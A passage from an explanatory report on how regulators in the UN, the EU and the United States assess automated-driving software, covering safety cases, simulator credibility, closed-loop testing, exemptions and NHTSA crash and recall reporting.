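According to a meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative explained in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. A manufacturer therefore has to persuade the assessor that its own choice of tests was good enough, rather than just complete a fixed list.

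According to UN News (2026), the car must drive at least as well as a competent human, and virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria. The law firm Sidley's analysis of the March draft, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), says that authorities would judge whether each test environment was suitable and could demand demonstrations, audits or more tests.

A proposed amendment from June, also on GlobalAutoRegs, would make manufacturers document the coverage and limitations of each simulation toolchain, meaning a simulator together with the models and programs used with it. This could be very useful to an assessor. In the small-car study, for example, the simulated car turned more tightly than the real one, and an assessor who read this in the documentation would know not to rely on the simulator's results for tight bends.

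How strict the rules are in practice will depend partly on how assessors interpret words like "credible". Draft guidance listed on GlobalAutoRegs explains the rules and gives examples, including for the parts on simulator credibility and confirmatory tests. An official quoted in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the international motoring federation FIA, called the rules "the beginning of an evolving regulatory framework" and said the true test would be experience on the road.

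### What the EU rules ask for

Since 2022, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* has set the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles that operate in a predefined area, travel a fixed route between two points or park themselves in a predefined car park.

The 2022 text requires that the car not increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles, either overall or in any safety-relevant scenario. The scenario requirement partly answers Koopman's objection to averages, if the scenarios cover each group at risk. It also calls for much more evidence, because a developer needs enough tests of each scenario.

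The approval authority begins with the manufacturer's documents, making spot checks to see whether the safety argument is logical and the tests cover a reasonable range of scenarios. It may also consider minimum coverage thresholds. It must then verify selected functions on a track and check the car's overall behaviour in real driving. The tests must also include faults, which testers create by sending false signals to the car's components, and scenarios such as a hard-to-detect object.

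Manufacturers may use simulation, particularly for scenarios that are difficult to run on a track or road. They must show what the simulator covers, that it is valid for the scenario being tested and that its results correlate with physical tests. Simulation cannot replace the physical tests that the regulation requires.

This standard is demanding, but manufacturers can compare the simulator with reality only in situations they can stage physically, and they need it most for situations that are too dangerous or difficult to stage. A simulator that predicts braking accurately on a dry track may still be wrong about a skid on ice in front of a cyclist. The comparison supports the simulator's results in dangerous scenarios only if its models of tyres, sensors and road users remain accurate there.

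Several of the EU's requirements need a closed-loop test, in some cases with traffic that reacts to the car. The car must not disrupt traffic, for instance by stopping in its lane too often when it meets a problem, and it must cooperate with others when merging into dense traffic. Single-frame tests can still help with missed and false detections, which are among the hazards that a manufacturer must control under the regulation.

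The authority also cannot test every combination of speed, light and road, so the manufacturer's safety assessment must show that the car remains under control in untested conditions within its operational design domain. The manufacturer's procedures therefore matter as well as its results, and it needs a certificate for its safety management system. The certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority can withdraw it.

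The European Commission amended these rules in March 2026 with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). The text on Europalov, a Norwegian website about EU law, says it is now appropriate to lift an earlier limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each type of vehicle, starting with cars that park themselves. The change took effect on 24 March, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026). The regulation's wording suggests that the limit still applies to robotaxis.

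### What the United States requires

The United States does not yet have a federal performance standard for automated driving. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) says the agency began work on one in March 2026. Until it finishes, no such standard specifies which driving tests the software must pass or how closely a simulator must match the road.

Existing federal standards cover equipment such as brakes and windscreen wipers. They affect robotaxis mainly when a manufacturer wants to leave out equipment meant for a human driver. The manufacturer can then apply for an exemption, which on most grounds covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* lists evidence that applicants might submit. For a new safety feature, this can include test reports giving the objectives,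 environment, measures and results. The guidance is not binding, and NHTSA reviews applications individually.

NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* describes a voluntary scheme in which developers can tell the public how they address safety. In January 2025, NHTSA (2025) proposed a programme that would require applicants to have independent assessments of their safety processes, including their safety cases. NHTSA's July 2026 account of its recent work does not mention that proposal.

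The United States voted for the UN's Global Technical Regulation, but adopting it as a federal standard could be difficult. US law requires such standards to use objective terms and test procedures. Objective criteria are much harder to write for judging whether a safety case is convincing than for simple tests, such as whether a car stops before a dummy pedestrian at a given speed. However, developers can tune their software to the scenarios in fixed tests without making it safer in others.

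### What crashes and recalls reveal afterwards

A federal order requires companies to report certain crashes. From June 2025, when the current version took effect, to the end of that year, NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving driver-assistance systems, which still need a human driver. These figures do not give a crash rate without the miles driven, and a report does not mean the software was at fault.

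From June 2025 to July 2026, NHTSA's contact with the reporting companies contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. These totals combine both kinds of system. Each recall indicates that vehicles reached the road with a safety problem that the company had either missed in testing or judged acceptable. The totals do not include which parts failed, so they cannot be used to determine whether single-frame tests or full missions would have been more likely to prevent the recalls.

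If a car kept its sensor data, engineers could replay the moments before a crash to work out what kind of test could have found the fault. If the detector misses a pedestrian in the stored images, a single-frame test with similar images could probably have revealed the problem. If every module produces reasonable output on the stored data but the car still drove badly, the cause more likely lies in timing, feedback or the way the modules work together, and finding it would have required a closed-loop test. This procedure is an inference from the studies of component and system failures, and NHTSA does not prescribe it.

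The replay also benefits from hindsight, because the detector may fail on a crash image of a kind nobody would have thought to include in the test set. The UN rules require automated vehicles to record safety-relevant data, which could help developers add these situations to later tests if the recordings include the sensor output.
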